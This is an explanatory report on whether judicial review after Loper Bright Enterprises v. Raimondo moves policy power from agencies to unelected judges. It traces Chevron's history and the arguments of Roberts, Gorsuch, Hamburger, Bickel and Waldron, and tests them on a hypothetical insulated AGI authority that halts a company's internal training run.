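# Whether stronger judicial review merely moves unelected power from agencies to judges

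## What agencies and judges each decide, before and after Loper Bright

In judicial review, a court examines whether a public body acted within the law. In the United States, much of this review concerns agencies, which make rules, decide cases or enforce law under powers that Congress gives them by statute. Voters elect neither the officials who run agencies nor the federal judges who review their work. For forty years, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which requires judges to find the best reading themselves. Defenders of the change say it restores the separation of powers, while critics say it only moves policy decisions from one unelected body to another.

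An insulated AGI authority is a good test case. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. The authority would be a public body that licenses, halts or itself runs the most capable AI projects, and elected officials could not dismiss its heads at will. Such bodies are usually insulated by removal protection, a statutory rule that an official can be dismissed only for stated causes such as neglect of duty. No such AGI authority exists, and it would now be hard to insulate one in the US because the Supreme Court struck down most legal protections for agency independence in June 2026, as Totenberg reported in *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government's regulatory structure* (2026).

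### From statute to lawsuit

An agency has only the powers that a statute gives it, and most lawsuits against agencies claim that the agency has exceeded them. The fishing dispute behind Loper Bright is typical. Congress passed the Magnuson-Stevens Act in 1976 to deal with overfishing off the US coast, and the National Marine Fisheries Service administers it. Regional councils draft a plan for each fishery, and the Service approves the plans and issues them as regulations.

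Under the Act, a plan may require boats to carry observers who collect data. Congress named three groups of vessels that must pay for the observers, and capped the fee for two of them at two or three percent of the value of the catch. Atlantic herring boats as a class are not in any of the three groups, and Congress did not specify whether the Service could make them pay.

The Service paid for the observers itself for a time, but in 2020 it issued a rule that aimed to put observers on half of the trips by certain herring boats. If the Service wanted an observer aboard but declined to pay for one, the owner had to hire one. The Service put the cost at up to $710 a day, enough to cut an owner's annual returns by as much as a fifth. Four family businesses sued, arguing that the Act gave the Service no power to charge them. They lost in the trial court and again before a divided appeals court.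 The owners of two other boats lost a parallel case in a different part of the country. The Supreme Court took both cases, but only to decide whether to keep the old rule of deference. It sent the question of who pays for the observers back to the lower courts without ruling on it.

The boat owners sued under a provision that draws on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute that sets out how agencies must act and how courts review them. Section 706 of the APA (U.S. Code, *Scope of review*, 2011) allows a court to set aside unlawful agency action or compel action that an agency has unlawfully withheld. Section 705 allows a court to postpone an agency's action while the case is pending.

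Old rules are open to challenge as well as new ones. Three days after Loper Bright, the Court held in Corner Post that a company's time limit for suing starts when the agency applies the rule to that company, not when the agency issues it. Josh Chafetz, a Georgetown law professor, pointed out to a House committee that no rule is now too old to challenge (Chafetz 2024, *Congress in a Post-Chevron World*).

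Nearly all of this happens in the lower courts. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) estimates that the Supreme Court hears about 75 cases a year, of which only a handful depend on an agency's reading of the law. A single lower court may handle thousands of cases of all kinds.

### Law, fact and policy

The herring boat owners sued over what a statute means, which is one of three things a court may review. In *The Future is Loper Bright*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, the law professor Chad Squitieri (2025) sorts most agency decisions into conclusions of law, findings of fact and policy decisions. In the herring case, whether the Act allows the Service to charge boat owners is a question of law, what an observer costs per day is a question of fact, and whether to put observers on half of all trips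 or a quarter is a policy choice.

Congress set different standards for reviewing law, policy and fact in section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act. Courts "decide all relevant questions of law". They set aside a policy choice only if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", and findings of fact from a formal hearing only if substantial evidence does not support them.

Lawyers call the test for policy choices arbitrary-and-capricious review, and its modern form comes from the 1983 case State Farm. The agency must examine the relevant data and explain how the facts it found connect to the choice it made. A judge who would have chosen differently must still uphold a reasonable decision. The test is lenient, but agencies sometimes fail it. In Ohio v. EPA (2024), the Supreme Court found an air pollution plan from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) likely to be arbitrary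 because the agency had not responded reasonably to public comments.

Loper Bright concerns only the first of these standards, the one for questions of law.

### Chevron's two steps

The old rule took its name from Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council, which the Court decided in 1984. In 1977 Congress had required certain states to issue permits for "new or modified major stationary sources" of air pollution, but it had not specified whether a source was a single smokestack or a whole plant. In 1981 the EPA allowed states to treat a whole plant as one source. An owner could then install or alter equipment without a permit as long as the plant's total emissions did not rise.

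The Court upheld the EPA's rule and laid down a method for cases like it:

1. The court asked whether Congress had "directly spoken to the precise question at issue". If it had, Congress's answer bound the agency and the court alike.
2. If the statute was silent or ambiguous on the point, the court asked whether the agency's reading was a permissible one. If so, the court had to accept it, even if the judges would have read the statute differently on their own.

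The Court later explained the method as a presumption that when Congress left an ambiguity in a statute that an agency administers, it wanted the agency to resolve it.

This let an agency adopt one reading of a statute under one president and the opposite reading under the next, as long as courts found both reasonable. From 2005, an agency could also replace a court's earlier reading of a statute, unless that court had found the statute unambiguous.

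Chevron deference applied only where Congress had given the agency power to make rules with the force of law, and in practice mostly to rules issued after public notice and comment or decisions reached in formal hearings. The major questions doctrine also limited deference, and it still applies. When an agency claims a power of vast economic and political significance, courts expect Congress to have granted it clearly, and do not accept vague or modest wording as its source.

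When the Supreme Court overruled Chevron in 2024, it had not deferred to an agency under that precedent for eight years. The lower courts had no authority to abandon Chevron, so they kept applying it until then.

### What the Court held in Loper Bright

Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six Justices, relied on section 706 of the APA to hold that a court must exercise independent judgment (de novo review) about whether an agency has acted within its statutory authority, and may not defer "simply because a statute is ambiguous". On this view, every statute has a single best meaning, which the court finds with the ordinary tools of interpretation: the text, its context and established canons. A court can no longer uphold an agency's reading just because it is reasonable. "If it is not the best, it is not permissible," Roberts wrote. Mila Sohoni, a Stanford law professor, stresses in *Chevron's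 Legacy* that the holding is at most a reading of the APA and does not rest on the Constitution.

Agencies still decide some questions after Loper Bright, because the best reading of a statute may be that Congress left the choice to the agency. This report calls such a choice delegated discretion, and the opinion gives three kinds of example.

Congress sometimes tells an agency to define a term. Federal wage law, for example, exempts workers who provide "companionship services" and leaves the labor secretary to define those words by regulation. Congress may also let an agency "fill up the details" of a statutory scheme, or it may use a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable", as when it told the EPA to regulate power plants if the agency's head finds regulation "appropriate and necessary". In all of these cases, the court decides the limits of the agency's discretion and checks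 that the agency reasoned properly within them.

It is less clear how explicitly Congress must delegate authority. Sohoni observes that none of the statutes the Court gives as examples uses special wording to do so. The Congressional Research Service reads the opinion as leaving open whether courts may recognize a delegation that Congress only implied. Agencies have already lost cases because courts found no delegation. In 2024 the federal health department argued that the No Surprises Act, which set up an arbitration system, empowered it to tell arbitrators how to weigh certain factors. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Congress had left the weighing to the arbitrators.

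Even where Congress has delegated nothing to an agency, a court can give weight to the agency's reading of a statute. Under Skidmore v. Swift (1944), judges decide how much weight it deserves by looking at how thoroughly the agency considered the question, how sound its reasoning is and whether it has kept to the same view over time. The Court said such a reading has "power to persuade, if lacking power to control". Courts give especially heavy weight to a reading that dates from the statute's passage or rests on facts within the agency's expertise.

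Lower courts have not settled how much weight to give an agency's reading of a statute. The Eleventh Circuit found a Labor Department reading persuasive partly because the department had held it for 80 years. The Fifth Circuit held that a long-standing reading could not outweigh clear text. The Ninth Circuit deferred the most, describing an immigration board's reading as "entitled to" deference and accepting it without working out the best reading for itself. That approach is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's instructions from a few months earlier.

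The Court also said that earlier rulings that used Chevron to uphold a particular agency action remain precedent, and that reliance on Chevron is not by itself enough reason to overrule them. The 1984 ruling that upheld the EPA's plant-wide definition therefore still stands. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, a study of the first 14 months of cases, describes judges who first ask whether an old Chevron ruling already covers the term, then whether the term is really ambiguous, and only then what its best reading is. The study pieced this order together from many decisions, and the rigor of the judges' analysis varied greatly.

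### What the Court left alone

Loper Bright changed how courts review an agency's reading of a statute, but not how they review facts or policy. Squitieri, who welcomed the decision, called it "in some sense small potatoes" for this reason. He also pointed to Seven County, a 2025 environmental case in which the Court told judges to give "substantial deference" to agency choices that depend on facts, context and policy. Loper Bright also left in place the separate rule from Kisor v. Wilkie (2019), under which judges sometimes defer to an agency's reading of its own regulations.

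Who decides therefore often depends on whether a judge treats an issue as one of law or as one of fact and policy, and the line is hard to draw. In 1944 the Court deferred to a labor board's finding that adult newspaper sellers were "employees" covered by federal labor law. The Loper Bright majority read that case as applying a statutory term to particular facts, so it did not treat the case as precedent for deference on pure questions of law. But some scholars think Chevron itself could be read the same way, the Congressional Research Service reports. To decide what counts as a "stationary source", the EPA had to study who owns industrial facilities and how they are laid out. A judge could treat that as legal interpretation or as expert judgment about facts, and the standard of review would differ accordingly.

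### One halt order under both regimes

Suppose Congress creates the insulated AGI authority and lets it halt any training run posing "unreasonable risk to the public". A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model. A company is training a model that only its own staff will use, to write code and plan experiments. After a formal hearing, the authority halts the run. It reasons that thieves could steal the model, or the model could break into outside systems, so people who never use it are still in danger. The company sues, arguing that a model poses a risk "to the public" only if the public can use it.

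Whether those words can cover a purely internal model is a question of law. What the model did in tests and how well the company guards it are questions of fact. How much risk is too much, and whether to stop the run or demand better security, are policy choices.

Under Chevron, the court would first look for an answer in the statute. If Congress had defined "the public" as everyone outside the company, that would settle the matter. Without a definition, a judge would probably find the phrase ambiguous and ask only whether the authority's reading was reasonable, which it seems to be. The authority would therefore decide what the phrase means, and the company would lose on this point even if the judge thought the company's reading was better. A later head of the authority could reverse that reading and exempt internal models, and the change would probably stand too if the authority gave a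 reasoned explanation.

The first possibility under Loper Bright is that the phrase has one best reading, which the judge would decide. The authority would argue that Congress must have had unreleased models in mind, because it gave the authority power over training runs, which come before any release. The company might point to another part of the Act that covers internal models and requires only reports. Skidmore respect would help the authority a little. The authority could offer expertise on how models escape or get stolen, and perhaps a reading that dates from the Act's first months, but as a new body it would have no long record of consistency.

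If the judge sides with the company, the order is invalid, however alarming the test results were. If the judge sides with the authority, the halt survives this part of the challenge, but the court has now settled what the statute means, so a later head of the authority could not exclude internal models by reinterpreting it. That head could still decline to halt a particular run, since the statute permits halts but does not require them.

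Suppose that Congress had added the words "as the authority defines that phrase by regulation". The judge would still read the statute independently, and would conclude that Congress gave the authority the power to define the phrase. The judge would then uphold a regulation that covered internal models if it was reasoned and stayed within the limits of the statute. The judge would presumably strike down a regulation that counted a fall in the company's own profits as a "risk to the public".

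Without those added words, a court may treat the two parts of the phrase differently. "Unreasonable" closely resembles the Court's own examples of flexible language, and Chafetz lists "harmful", "reasonable" and "appropriate" as words with which Congress can signal broad discretion. "The public" looks more like an ordinary term whose boundary a judge can find. A court could therefore decide for itself whether internal models count, and let the authority decide how much risk is too much. The court would also decide which of the words give the authority discretion.

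The company would probably also raise the major questions doctrine, arguing that a power to stop leading AI projects has enormous economic significance. In this example, Congress plainly granted the power to halt training runs, but whether that power covers a company's internal work depends on three general words. The Center for AI Policy's *Supreme Court's Chevron Ruling Underscores the Need for Clear Congressional Action* (2024), the advocacy group's statement on the day of the decision, urged Congress to delegate authority expressly to an AI safety regulator and pointed to suggested wording in the group's model bill.

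Both before and after Loper Bright, the company could also challenge the authority's factual findings and its choice of remedy. The judge would ask whether the authority had examined the test data, addressed the company's security evidence, and explained why it stopped the run when stricter safeguards might have been enough. The company could also ask the court to postpone the halt. If the court agreed, training might continue while the judge considered whether it was too dangerous to allow.

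## The case that stronger review restores the separation of powers

In the halt-order example, a judge who prefers the company's reading of "the public" will void the order. Supporters of Loper Bright deny that this judge has taken over the authority's work. In their view, Congress sets the authority's powers, the authority uses them, and the judge decides whether it has stayed within them. They defend this division by appealing to the text of the law, fairness to the people agencies regulate, stability, and democracy. The arguments from stability and democracy also depend on how agencies and Congress behave, and the evidence about that is weaker than supporters suggest.

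### Section 706 and Marbury

Section 706 of the APA gives questions of law to the courts and makes no exception for unclear statutes. Congress included deferential standards for reviewing policy and fact but none for law, and the Supreme Court's majority took that omission as evidence that Congress did not intend courts to defer on legal questions. Roberts also pointed out that Congress used a single phrase to direct courts to interpret both constitutional and statutory provisions. Courts do not defer to an agency's reading of the Constitution, so he saw no basis in the text for deferring to its reading of a statute.

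The text reflects an older view of the judge's role. In Marbury v. Madison (1803), the case in which the Court first struck down an act of Congress, Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that judges have the duty "to say what the law is". Nineteenth-century courts gave weight to officials' readings of a statute, partly because the same officials had often drafted it, but judges who disagreed did not have to defer. Roberts reads the APA as writing that practice into law. The House and Senate reports on the bill support him, since both left the final decision on questions of law to the courts.

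The text does not quite settle the matter. Justice Elena Kagan pointed out in her dissent that Section 706 does not expressly require courts to decide legal questions afresh. The Court also sometimes deferred to agencies in the 1940s. In 1941, it accepted an agency's view that a railroad with arrangements at several coal mines was not a coal "producer". Roberts answered that such cases applied a term to particular facts, and that the Court was inconsistent even in those. In 1944, for example, it refused to defer to the federal price administrator on whether a warehouse counted as a "public utility".

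The better reply from Chevron's defenders was that a judge who defers is still obeying Congress, because Congress wanted the agency to fill the gap. Roberts thought this was a fiction, because many ambiguities are accidents of drafting or limited foresight. When two private parties dispute an unclear statute, the judge looks for the best reading rather than concluding that Congress let one of them decide. Roberts saw no reason the words should mean something different when one party is an agency. Gorsuch added that Kagan herself, writing with David Barron in 2001, had called the presumption a "fictionalized statement of legislative desire".

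This shows only that not every ambiguity is a delegation. Some may be, as the majority's own category of delegated discretion allows. The two sides disagree about who should decide by default when Congress has left no clue. Roberts took his answer from the APA, so Congress could presumably change it.

Thomas argued in his concurrence that Chevron was unconstitutional under either description of what agencies were doing. If resolving an ambiguity is legal interpretation, Chevron gave judicial power to the executive branch. If it is policymaking, Chevron let agencies make law, which is Congress's job. Under the majority's reasoning, Congress could require courts to accept an AGI authority's reasonable readings of its statute, but under Thomas's reasoning that requirement would be void. He wrote only for himself, although Gorsuch also thought deference was hard to reconcile with the Constitution.

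### Agencies as judges of their own power

An agency that resolves an ambiguity in its own statute is often deciding how much power it has. The National Marine Fisheries Service did this when it concluded it could make herring boats pay for observers. Gorsuch invoked the maxim that no one may be a judge in their own case. Roberts thought deference was least appropriate when the ambiguity concerned the scope of the agency's power.

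The fullest version of this argument comes from Philip Hamburger, a law professor at Columbia. In *Chevron Bias* (2016), he made two constitutional claims. First, judges hold an office that requires them to reach their own judgment about the law, so a judge who defers may be violating that duty. Second, the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process forbids judges to favor one side systematically. Chevron directed judges to prefer the government's legal position whenever the government was a party and the statute was unclear. In *Chevron on Stilts* (2018), Hamburger added that the government is also the most powerful party that ever appears in court.

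Gorsuch illustrated the argument with the case of Thomas Buffington, an Air Force veteran who received disability pay for an injury in the line of duty. Congress lets the Department of Veterans Affairs suspend that pay for periods when a veteran draws active service pay, and the department did so when Buffington returned to service. After he left again, his disability pay did not restart, because a department regulation required him to file a form he did not know about. The department eventually resumed the payments but kept some of the money it had withheld. The courts upheld the regulation as a permissible reading of the statute, without having to find that it was the best one.

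Christopher Walker, a scholar of administrative law, has defended deference by arguing that it may make judges less partisan, as he recounts in the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Over at Law and Liberty*. Hamburger replied that Walker's figures measured judges' loss of independence, and in Law & Liberty's *Chevron Bias, Illustrated by Statistics* he accused Walker of offering a false choice between judicial activism and judicial restraint. Judges who all side with the government will agree with one another more often, but Hamburger would not call that impartial.

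Whether deference amounts to bias depends on whether Congress meant agencies to resolve ambiguities in statutes. Judges also favor the government when they review policy choices, since they uphold reasonable decisions they would not have made themselves, but few people call that bias because Congress asked for it. A judge who defers to an agency's interpretation is likewise following instructions if Congress wanted the agency to resolve the ambiguity, but is otherwise letting one party write the law that decides the case.

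The worry about an agency judging the limits of its own power is more serious for an insulated AGI authority than for an ordinary agency. A president who thinks an ordinary agency has overreached can replace its head. If the president could not dismiss the AGI authority's heads, and the courts accepted any reasonable interpretation it gave of its own powers, Congress would have to pass a new statute or cut the authority's budget to rein it in.

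### Stability from one president to the next

Roberts held that a statute's meaning is fixed when Congress enacts it. He wrote that Chevron let agencies switch between reasonable readings, which left people who tried to plan around the law in "an eternal fog of uncertainty".

The standard example is net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not block or slow particular websites. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has broad powers over a "telecommunications service" and much weaker ones over an "information service", and broadband must be one or the other. The FCC chose the weaker powers under George W. Bush, switched to the broader ones under Obama, switched back under Trump and reversed itself again under Biden. Each time, the government defended its latest reading as reasonable. Gorsuch argued that large companies can keep up with such changes and even lobby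 for them, while ordinary people cannot. As an appeals judge, he had heard the case of Alfonzo De Niz Robles, an immigrant who had relied on a court's reading of immigration law. The immigration board later used Chevron to replace that reading with its own. Gorsuch's court stopped the board from applying its new reading retroactively to De Niz Robles, but could not stop it from applying that reading to later immigrants.

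In *Regulatory Settlement, Stare Decisis, and Loper Bright*, Lisa Schultz Bressman and Kevin Stack (2025) tried to count how often agencies reversed their readings of statutes. They searched decisions from January 2004 to January 2024 by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that used Chevron most. They kept the 96 decisions in which the court had upheld an agency's reading at Chevron's second step. In these cases the court had found the statute ambiguous, so the agency knew it was free to change its reading. They then traced what each agency did next to the rule, and counted a reversal when the agency adopted a wholly inconsistent reading of the statute.

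They found three:

- **Net neutrality.** The court upheld the Trump-era classification in 2019, and the FCC reversed it in 2024.
- **Union finances.** In 2003 the Labor Department required financial reports from mid-level union bodies, even those made up only of public-sector unions. It dropped that reading in 2010.
- **Career training.** In 2014 the Education Department reissued a rule that judged career programs by their students' debts. It rescinded the rule in 2019 and restored it in 2023.

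All three reversals came after the White House changed parties, as Gorsuch would have predicted, but they make up about 3 percent of the decisions. Agencies often amended the other rules, mostly to correct details, move deadlines or change parts unrelated to the disputed reading.

The study does not cover everything that worried Gorsuch. It leaves out rules that nobody challenged and agency rulings in individual cases, including the kind that affected De Niz Robles. Bressman and Stack agree that the change in Buffington's case was a reversal, but it falls outside the study because a different court heard it. Agencies have also had little time to reverse rules that the court upheld near the end of the period. The study defines reversal narrowly. The Fish and Wildlife Service took the gray wolf off the endangered list in some states, then in most of the country, and then put it back after a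 court order. The study does not count this as a reversal because the Service never changed its view of its legal powers. A rancher might consider it one, but Loper Bright would not have helped the rancher, since agencies can still change their minds about facts and policy.

Even a few reversals may do harm if they are large. Richard Pierce, a law professor who had long defended Chevron, turned against it in 2021 partly because investors discount projects that the next administration might undo. His argument is a good one for broadband, but the majority described the problem as general to regulatory law, and the D.C. Circuit's record does not support that.

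Loper Bright could also cause instability. Earlier Chevron rulings remain precedent, but Senator Eric Schmitt (2025), in *The Post-Chevron Working Group Report*, urges conservative lawyers to bring new challenges to regulations that courts upheld under Chevron. Bressman and Stack want courts to demand an extraordinary reason before reopening such cases. If judges side with Schmitt, they could easily unsettle more rules than the three that agencies reversed in the study.

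### Hard choices for Congress

The democratic argument is that agencies have been making decisions that belong to elected legislators. Hamburger, in *Administrative Harms*, describes the constitutional design as pairing political lawmaking with unpolitical judging. He treats both as freedoms, because people should live under laws that their representatives made and have independent judges apply them. When an agency cannot stretch an old statute to cover a new problem, the president has to ask Congress for a new law. Members must then vote, and voters can see how they voted.

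Roberts added that Congress can revise a statute if it dislikes a court's interpretation. If Congress responds, the court has only returned the decision to elected officials, but if Congress does nothing, the court's interpretation stands.

So far Congress has done little. Schmitt complained that it had "sat on its hands", and he doubted that meaningful reform could get the sixty votes it would need in the Senate. He chaired a group of twenty Republican senators who wrote to the 101 agencies that had each published at least fifty final rules since 2000, asking how they were adapting to Loper Bright. Twenty agencies never replied, and 27 told the senators little more than to consult the Federal Register, the government's official journal of rules. Schmitt concluded that no agency had adequately prepared. His report gives only his views, and he is a declared opponent of what he calls the administrative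 state, so the counts are more reliable than his conclusion. The survey measures how agencies responded, but the democratic argument depends on Congress.

More than a year later, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Congress Could Just Say What It Delegates* (2026) reported that no chamber, committee or drafting office had changed how it writes delegations since the decision. The think tank gives no method for this finding and advocates its own reform, but a single committee with new drafting rules would disprove the claim. The Senate drafting office last publicly updated its manual in February 1997.

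Under this modest reform, a committee would adopt standard wording that names the subject of the regulations, lists what they must cover, sets a deadline and ends the rulemaking power after ten years unless Congress renews it. The committee would also publish a list of every rule it thinks a bill authorizes. Montana already requires each grant of rulemaking power to describe what the rules may and may not contain. The European Union has similar requirements and standard clauses, which its parliament won after about twenty years of pressure.

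The prediction that stronger review would lead Congress to legislate more has little support so far, though two years is a short time for Congress to change its habits. The principle that legislators should make the law does not depend on how quickly they act. If Congress drafted the statute for an AGI authority as it drafts statutes now, judges would probably have to decide many of the limits on the authority's power.

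### Judgment without force or will

Supporters also answer the charge that power has merely moved from one unelected body to another by citing *The Federalist* No. 78, the 1788 essay in which Alexander Hamilton defended the proposed federal courts. Hamilton wrote that courts have "neither Force nor Will, but merely judgment", a line that Roberts and Gorsuch both quoted. Courts command no army, control no money and rely on the executive to carry out their rulings.

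An agency can start a program, hire inspectors, write rules and fine people who break them, while judges rule only on the disputes that people bring to them. A judge who finds that the National Marine Fisheries Service cannot charge herring boats for observers cannot design a better observer program or pay for one. A judge who voids an order halting an AI training run cannot set safety standards for the next one. On this view, nobody, including the courts, can use most of the power that an agency loses until Congress acts.

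This difference between courts and agencies is real but smaller than Hamilton's phrase suggests. Courts can order agencies to act as well as block new regulation. When a court rejects an agency's repeal of a rule, the old rule stays in force. In Massachusetts v. EPA (2007), the EPA argued that the Clean Air Act gave it no power to regulate greenhouse gases, and that it would decline to use that power even if it had it. The Supreme Court rejected both positions, and its reading of the statute confirmed a large power that the agency had denied having.

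The problem is harder when the statute is so vague that striking down the agency's action is itself a policy choice. After Loper Bright, the Sixth Circuit struck down the FCC's 2024 order on net neutrality. That ruling ended the FCC's rules and the opposite ruling would have kept them, so the judges had to decide which policy would prevail, even though they wrote none themselves. Similarly, if the two readings of "the public" are almost equally good, a judge who voids the halt order has decided that the training run may go on.

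Roberts would answer that Congress made the choice and the judge only reported it. He argued that interpretation does not become policymaking just because an agency could do it instead. This argument is convincing, but less so when careful readers with different politics would reach different results. Hamilton recognized this danger, warning that judges who exercised will instead of judgment would substitute their own wishes for the legislature's.

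For open-ended words such as "unreasonable", the majority has a better answer, which is that Congress delegated the choice. Ordinary terms with unclear boundaries, such as "source", "information service" or "the public", are the hardest. They seem like words a judge can define, but the definition settles a large question of policy. Hamburger accepts that judges will struggle with some statutes. Ballotpedia's *Arguments against judicial deference* quotes him as writing that they must draw the line anyway, because giving up independent judgment "is even worse". That is a reason to tolerate judges sometimes making policy, but it does not show that they never do.

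### The 2026 tariff ruling

If judges merely imposed their politics, they should go easy on presidents of their own party. But in a major case on February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 statute, did not authorize President Trump's emergency tariffs, as Anna Hickey (2026) reported in *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*. Trump had invoked the Act after declaring emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits. His tariffs included a 10 percent baseline on imports from all trading partners and up to 145 percent on certain Chinese goods, according to the American Society of International Law. The Court's main reason was that Congress had let the president "regulate" imports, and a power to regulate does not necessarily include a power to tax, according to the law firm Paul Weiss's summary, *Supreme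 Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*.

Roberts's opinion fits Hamilton's description of the judicial role well. "We claim no special competence in matters of economics or foreign affairs," he wrote, in a passage that Stefan Padfield (2026) quotes in *A Legal Analysis of the Supreme Court's Tariff Ruling*. The ruling removed the legal basis for much of the president's trade policy without setting a new one.

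The votes in the tariff case are good evidence that judges who read statutes independently can bind a president of their own party. Republican presidents had appointed all six Justices in the Loper Bright majority. TechNews' *Supreme Court overturns Trump IEEPA tariffs* lists three of them, Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett, as voting against the tariffs, together with the three Justices who had dissented in Loper Bright. Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh voted for the president. Three Republican appointees, two of them chosen by Trump, therefore read a statute against him on the central item of his economic agenda.

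The tariff decision is weaker evidence for Loper Bright in particular, because Chevron applied to agencies and these tariffs came from the president. The major questions doctrine already limited deference before 2024, so the Court would probably have read this statute for itself even without Loper Bright. The Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court strikes down Trump's sweeping 'Liberation Day' tariffs* (2026) called the decision a rare rebuke after a year in which Trump had won a series of cases at the Court. The split also raises doubt about the idea that a statute has a single best meaning, since six Justices who had endorsed that idea two years earlier divided three to three over how to read this one.

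### Strict review of law, light review of policy

*Neoclassical Administrative Law*, a 2017 working paper by Notre Dame law professor Jeffrey Pojanowski, proposed a way to limit the policy that judges make. Chevron was still in force, and Pojanowski wanted courts to stop deferring to agencies on what statutes mean, but also to interfere less than they then did with agencies' policy choices. He places himself between Hamburger, who regards much of the modern administrative state as unconstitutional, and Adrian Vermeule, a Harvard law professor who would have courts defer to agencies on both law and policy.

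Pojanowski shares the majority's confidence that legal reasoning can settle most disputes about meaning, and like Roberts he relies on the APA. But he accepts that the law sometimes does not determine an answer, and he thinks the agency should then make the choice, because judges have neither the expertise nor the mandate to do so. He therefore takes the charge of judicial policymaking more seriously than Hamburger does.

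In the halt-order case, the judge would interpret "the public" without deference, as under Loper Bright. But the company would presumably win less often than under current law when it argued that the authority had not properly explained why stricter safeguards would not be enough.

Loper Bright adopted only the part of Pojanowski's plan that has courts interpret statutes for themselves. Courts still apply the State Farm test to agencies' policy choices, and the Supreme Court reviewed such choices more strictly in Ohio v. EPA than in Seven County. A court that interprets the statute for itself and also examines the agency's policy reasoning closely has more power over agencies than Pojanowski wanted to give it.

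His plan also depends on a sharp line between law and policy, and he concedes that many readers will find his confidence in that line implausible. Telling judges to review policy lightly does little to restrain a judge who can choose to call the reach of "the public" a question of law.

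## The case that stronger review gives policy to unelected judges

The worry that judges make policy while claiming to interpret law is much older than Loper Bright. Alexander Bickel, a constitutional scholar at Yale, coined its usual name, the countermajoritarian difficulty, in *The Least Dangerous Branch* (1962). Critics of Loper Bright share his worry, but Bickel was writing about courts that strike down statutes, so his argument needs some changes before it applies to courts that only interpret them.

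### Bickel's countermajoritarian difficulty

The argument runs as follows:

1. In a democracy, the people make law through representatives whom they can vote out.
2. Federal judges are not such representatives. Nobody elects them, and they hold office for life.
3. When judges strike down a statute, they overrule the people's current representatives, who cannot restore it by an ordinary vote.
4. This kind of review therefore conflicts with majority rule, and anyone who supports it owes a special justification.

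Bickel wrote that a court that strikes down a statute "thwarts the will of representatives of the actual people of the here and now". He called judicial review "a deviant institution in the American democracy". The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2006) quotes both lines in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* and notes that Bickel had considered the reply that legislatures represent the majority badly. Bickel accepted that legislatures were imperfect but did not think this changed anything essential. He still defended judicial review as a way to hold the country to lasting principles, provided that courts used it sparingly.

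A court that interprets a statute claims to be carrying out Congress's decision. If the court gets that decision wrong, Congress can reverse the ruling with an ordinary law, called a statutory override. Reversing a constitutional ruling is harder because it takes an amendment, which needs two-thirds of both houses and three-quarters of the states. If judges held that the Act did not let an AGI authority halt a company's internal training runs, Congress could add a sentence granting that power. The third step of Bickel's argument therefore fails, at least in form.

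### Whether Congress can answer

Critics reply that Congress rarely manages to use this power. A bill needs the House, usually sixty votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. An article on Loper Bright in Resources, the magazine of the think tank Resources for the Future, adds that vague wording often helps a bill pass when legislators disagree about the details. If courts demand precise wording, Congress may pass no law at all. Congress would also need scientific expertise that it lacks and agencies have.

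But gridlock also protected agencies when Chevron gave them the last word on unclear statutes. Congress had to pass a new law to override an agency's reading, and the president could veto a bill that corrected his own officials. *The Political Construction of Administrative Law* (2017), an essay on the legal blog Balkinization, argues that polarization strengthens both courts and agencies because Congress can seldom restrain either.

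The critics' better point is that voters can no longer change how the government reads a statute by electing a new president. A court's reading now binds each new administration until Congress or the courts change it, which Roberts counts as stability.

Gridlock also complicates Justice Kagan's argument, in her dissent from the Supreme Court's decision, that Congress had accepted Chevron. Congress could have abolished the rule at any time in forty years, and it did not enact bills from 2017 and 2019 that would have done so. But if gridlock explains why Congress fails to correct courts, it may also explain why Congress never repealed Chevron. Kagan has stronger evidence in the hundreds of statutes that Congress did pass or renew over that period. Their drafters knew about Chevron and could have added a clause telling courts not to defer, but she knew of only two cases in which they had.

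More seriously, the Court might not let Congress restore deference. Joshua Sarnoff, a law professor at DePaul University, expects the current majority to strike down any statute that does so, and in *Supreme Court Confirms Judicial Supremacy Over Democracy and Expertise* he proposes amending the Constitution. If the Court did strike down such a statute, Congress could not respond through ordinary legislation, and Bickel's argument would apply in full. The majority opinion rests on the APA, so it gives Sarnoff's prediction little support, but Thomas has already said that the Constitution forbids deference.

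### Waldron's argument and its conditions

Waldron took the objection further than Bickel, arguing that courts should not have the final word when citizens disagree about rights.

Waldron also criticizes the quality of judges' decisions. He argues that judges neglect the moral question because they need to show legal authority for their rulings, so they write about texts and precedents instead. He gives the example of abortion, which the British House of Commons debated in 1966. About a hundred pages of its official record dealt with the status of the fetus, the predicament of pregnant women and the proper role of law. The US Supreme Court wrote about fifty pages in *Roe v. Wade*, but only a few paragraphs dealt with those issues.

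The other part is about legitimacy. Waldron imagines a citizen who has lost on a question of rights and asks why these particular people got to decide it, and why those who agreed with her did not get more weight. A legislature has a fair answer to both questions. She had an equal vote in choosing the legislators, and their majority voting gives each view equal weight. The Supreme Court also decides by majority vote, but she had no such vote in choosing the nine justices.

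Waldron attaches four conditions to this argument. The society must have:

- democratic institutions in reasonably good working order, with a legislature that all adults can vote for;
- courts in similarly good order;
- a commitment to individual and minority rights among most citizens and officials;
- real, good-faith disagreement about what those rights are.

Waldron's argument may fail if any of its conditions is not met, and he allows that American legislatures may be an exception. Because his case for legislatures assumes that they work, critics of Loper Bright can rely on it less the more they insist that Congress is too paralyzed to answer the courts.

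He also excludes judicial review of agencies from his argument. He writes that almost everyone agrees courts may require officials to stay within the law, even officials with some claim to an electoral mandate. When several colleagues asked about officials who act under very old statutes, or under statutes that courts must interpret heavily, he replied in a footnote that extending his argument to them might be "either a reductio ad absurdum of my argument or an attractive application of it".

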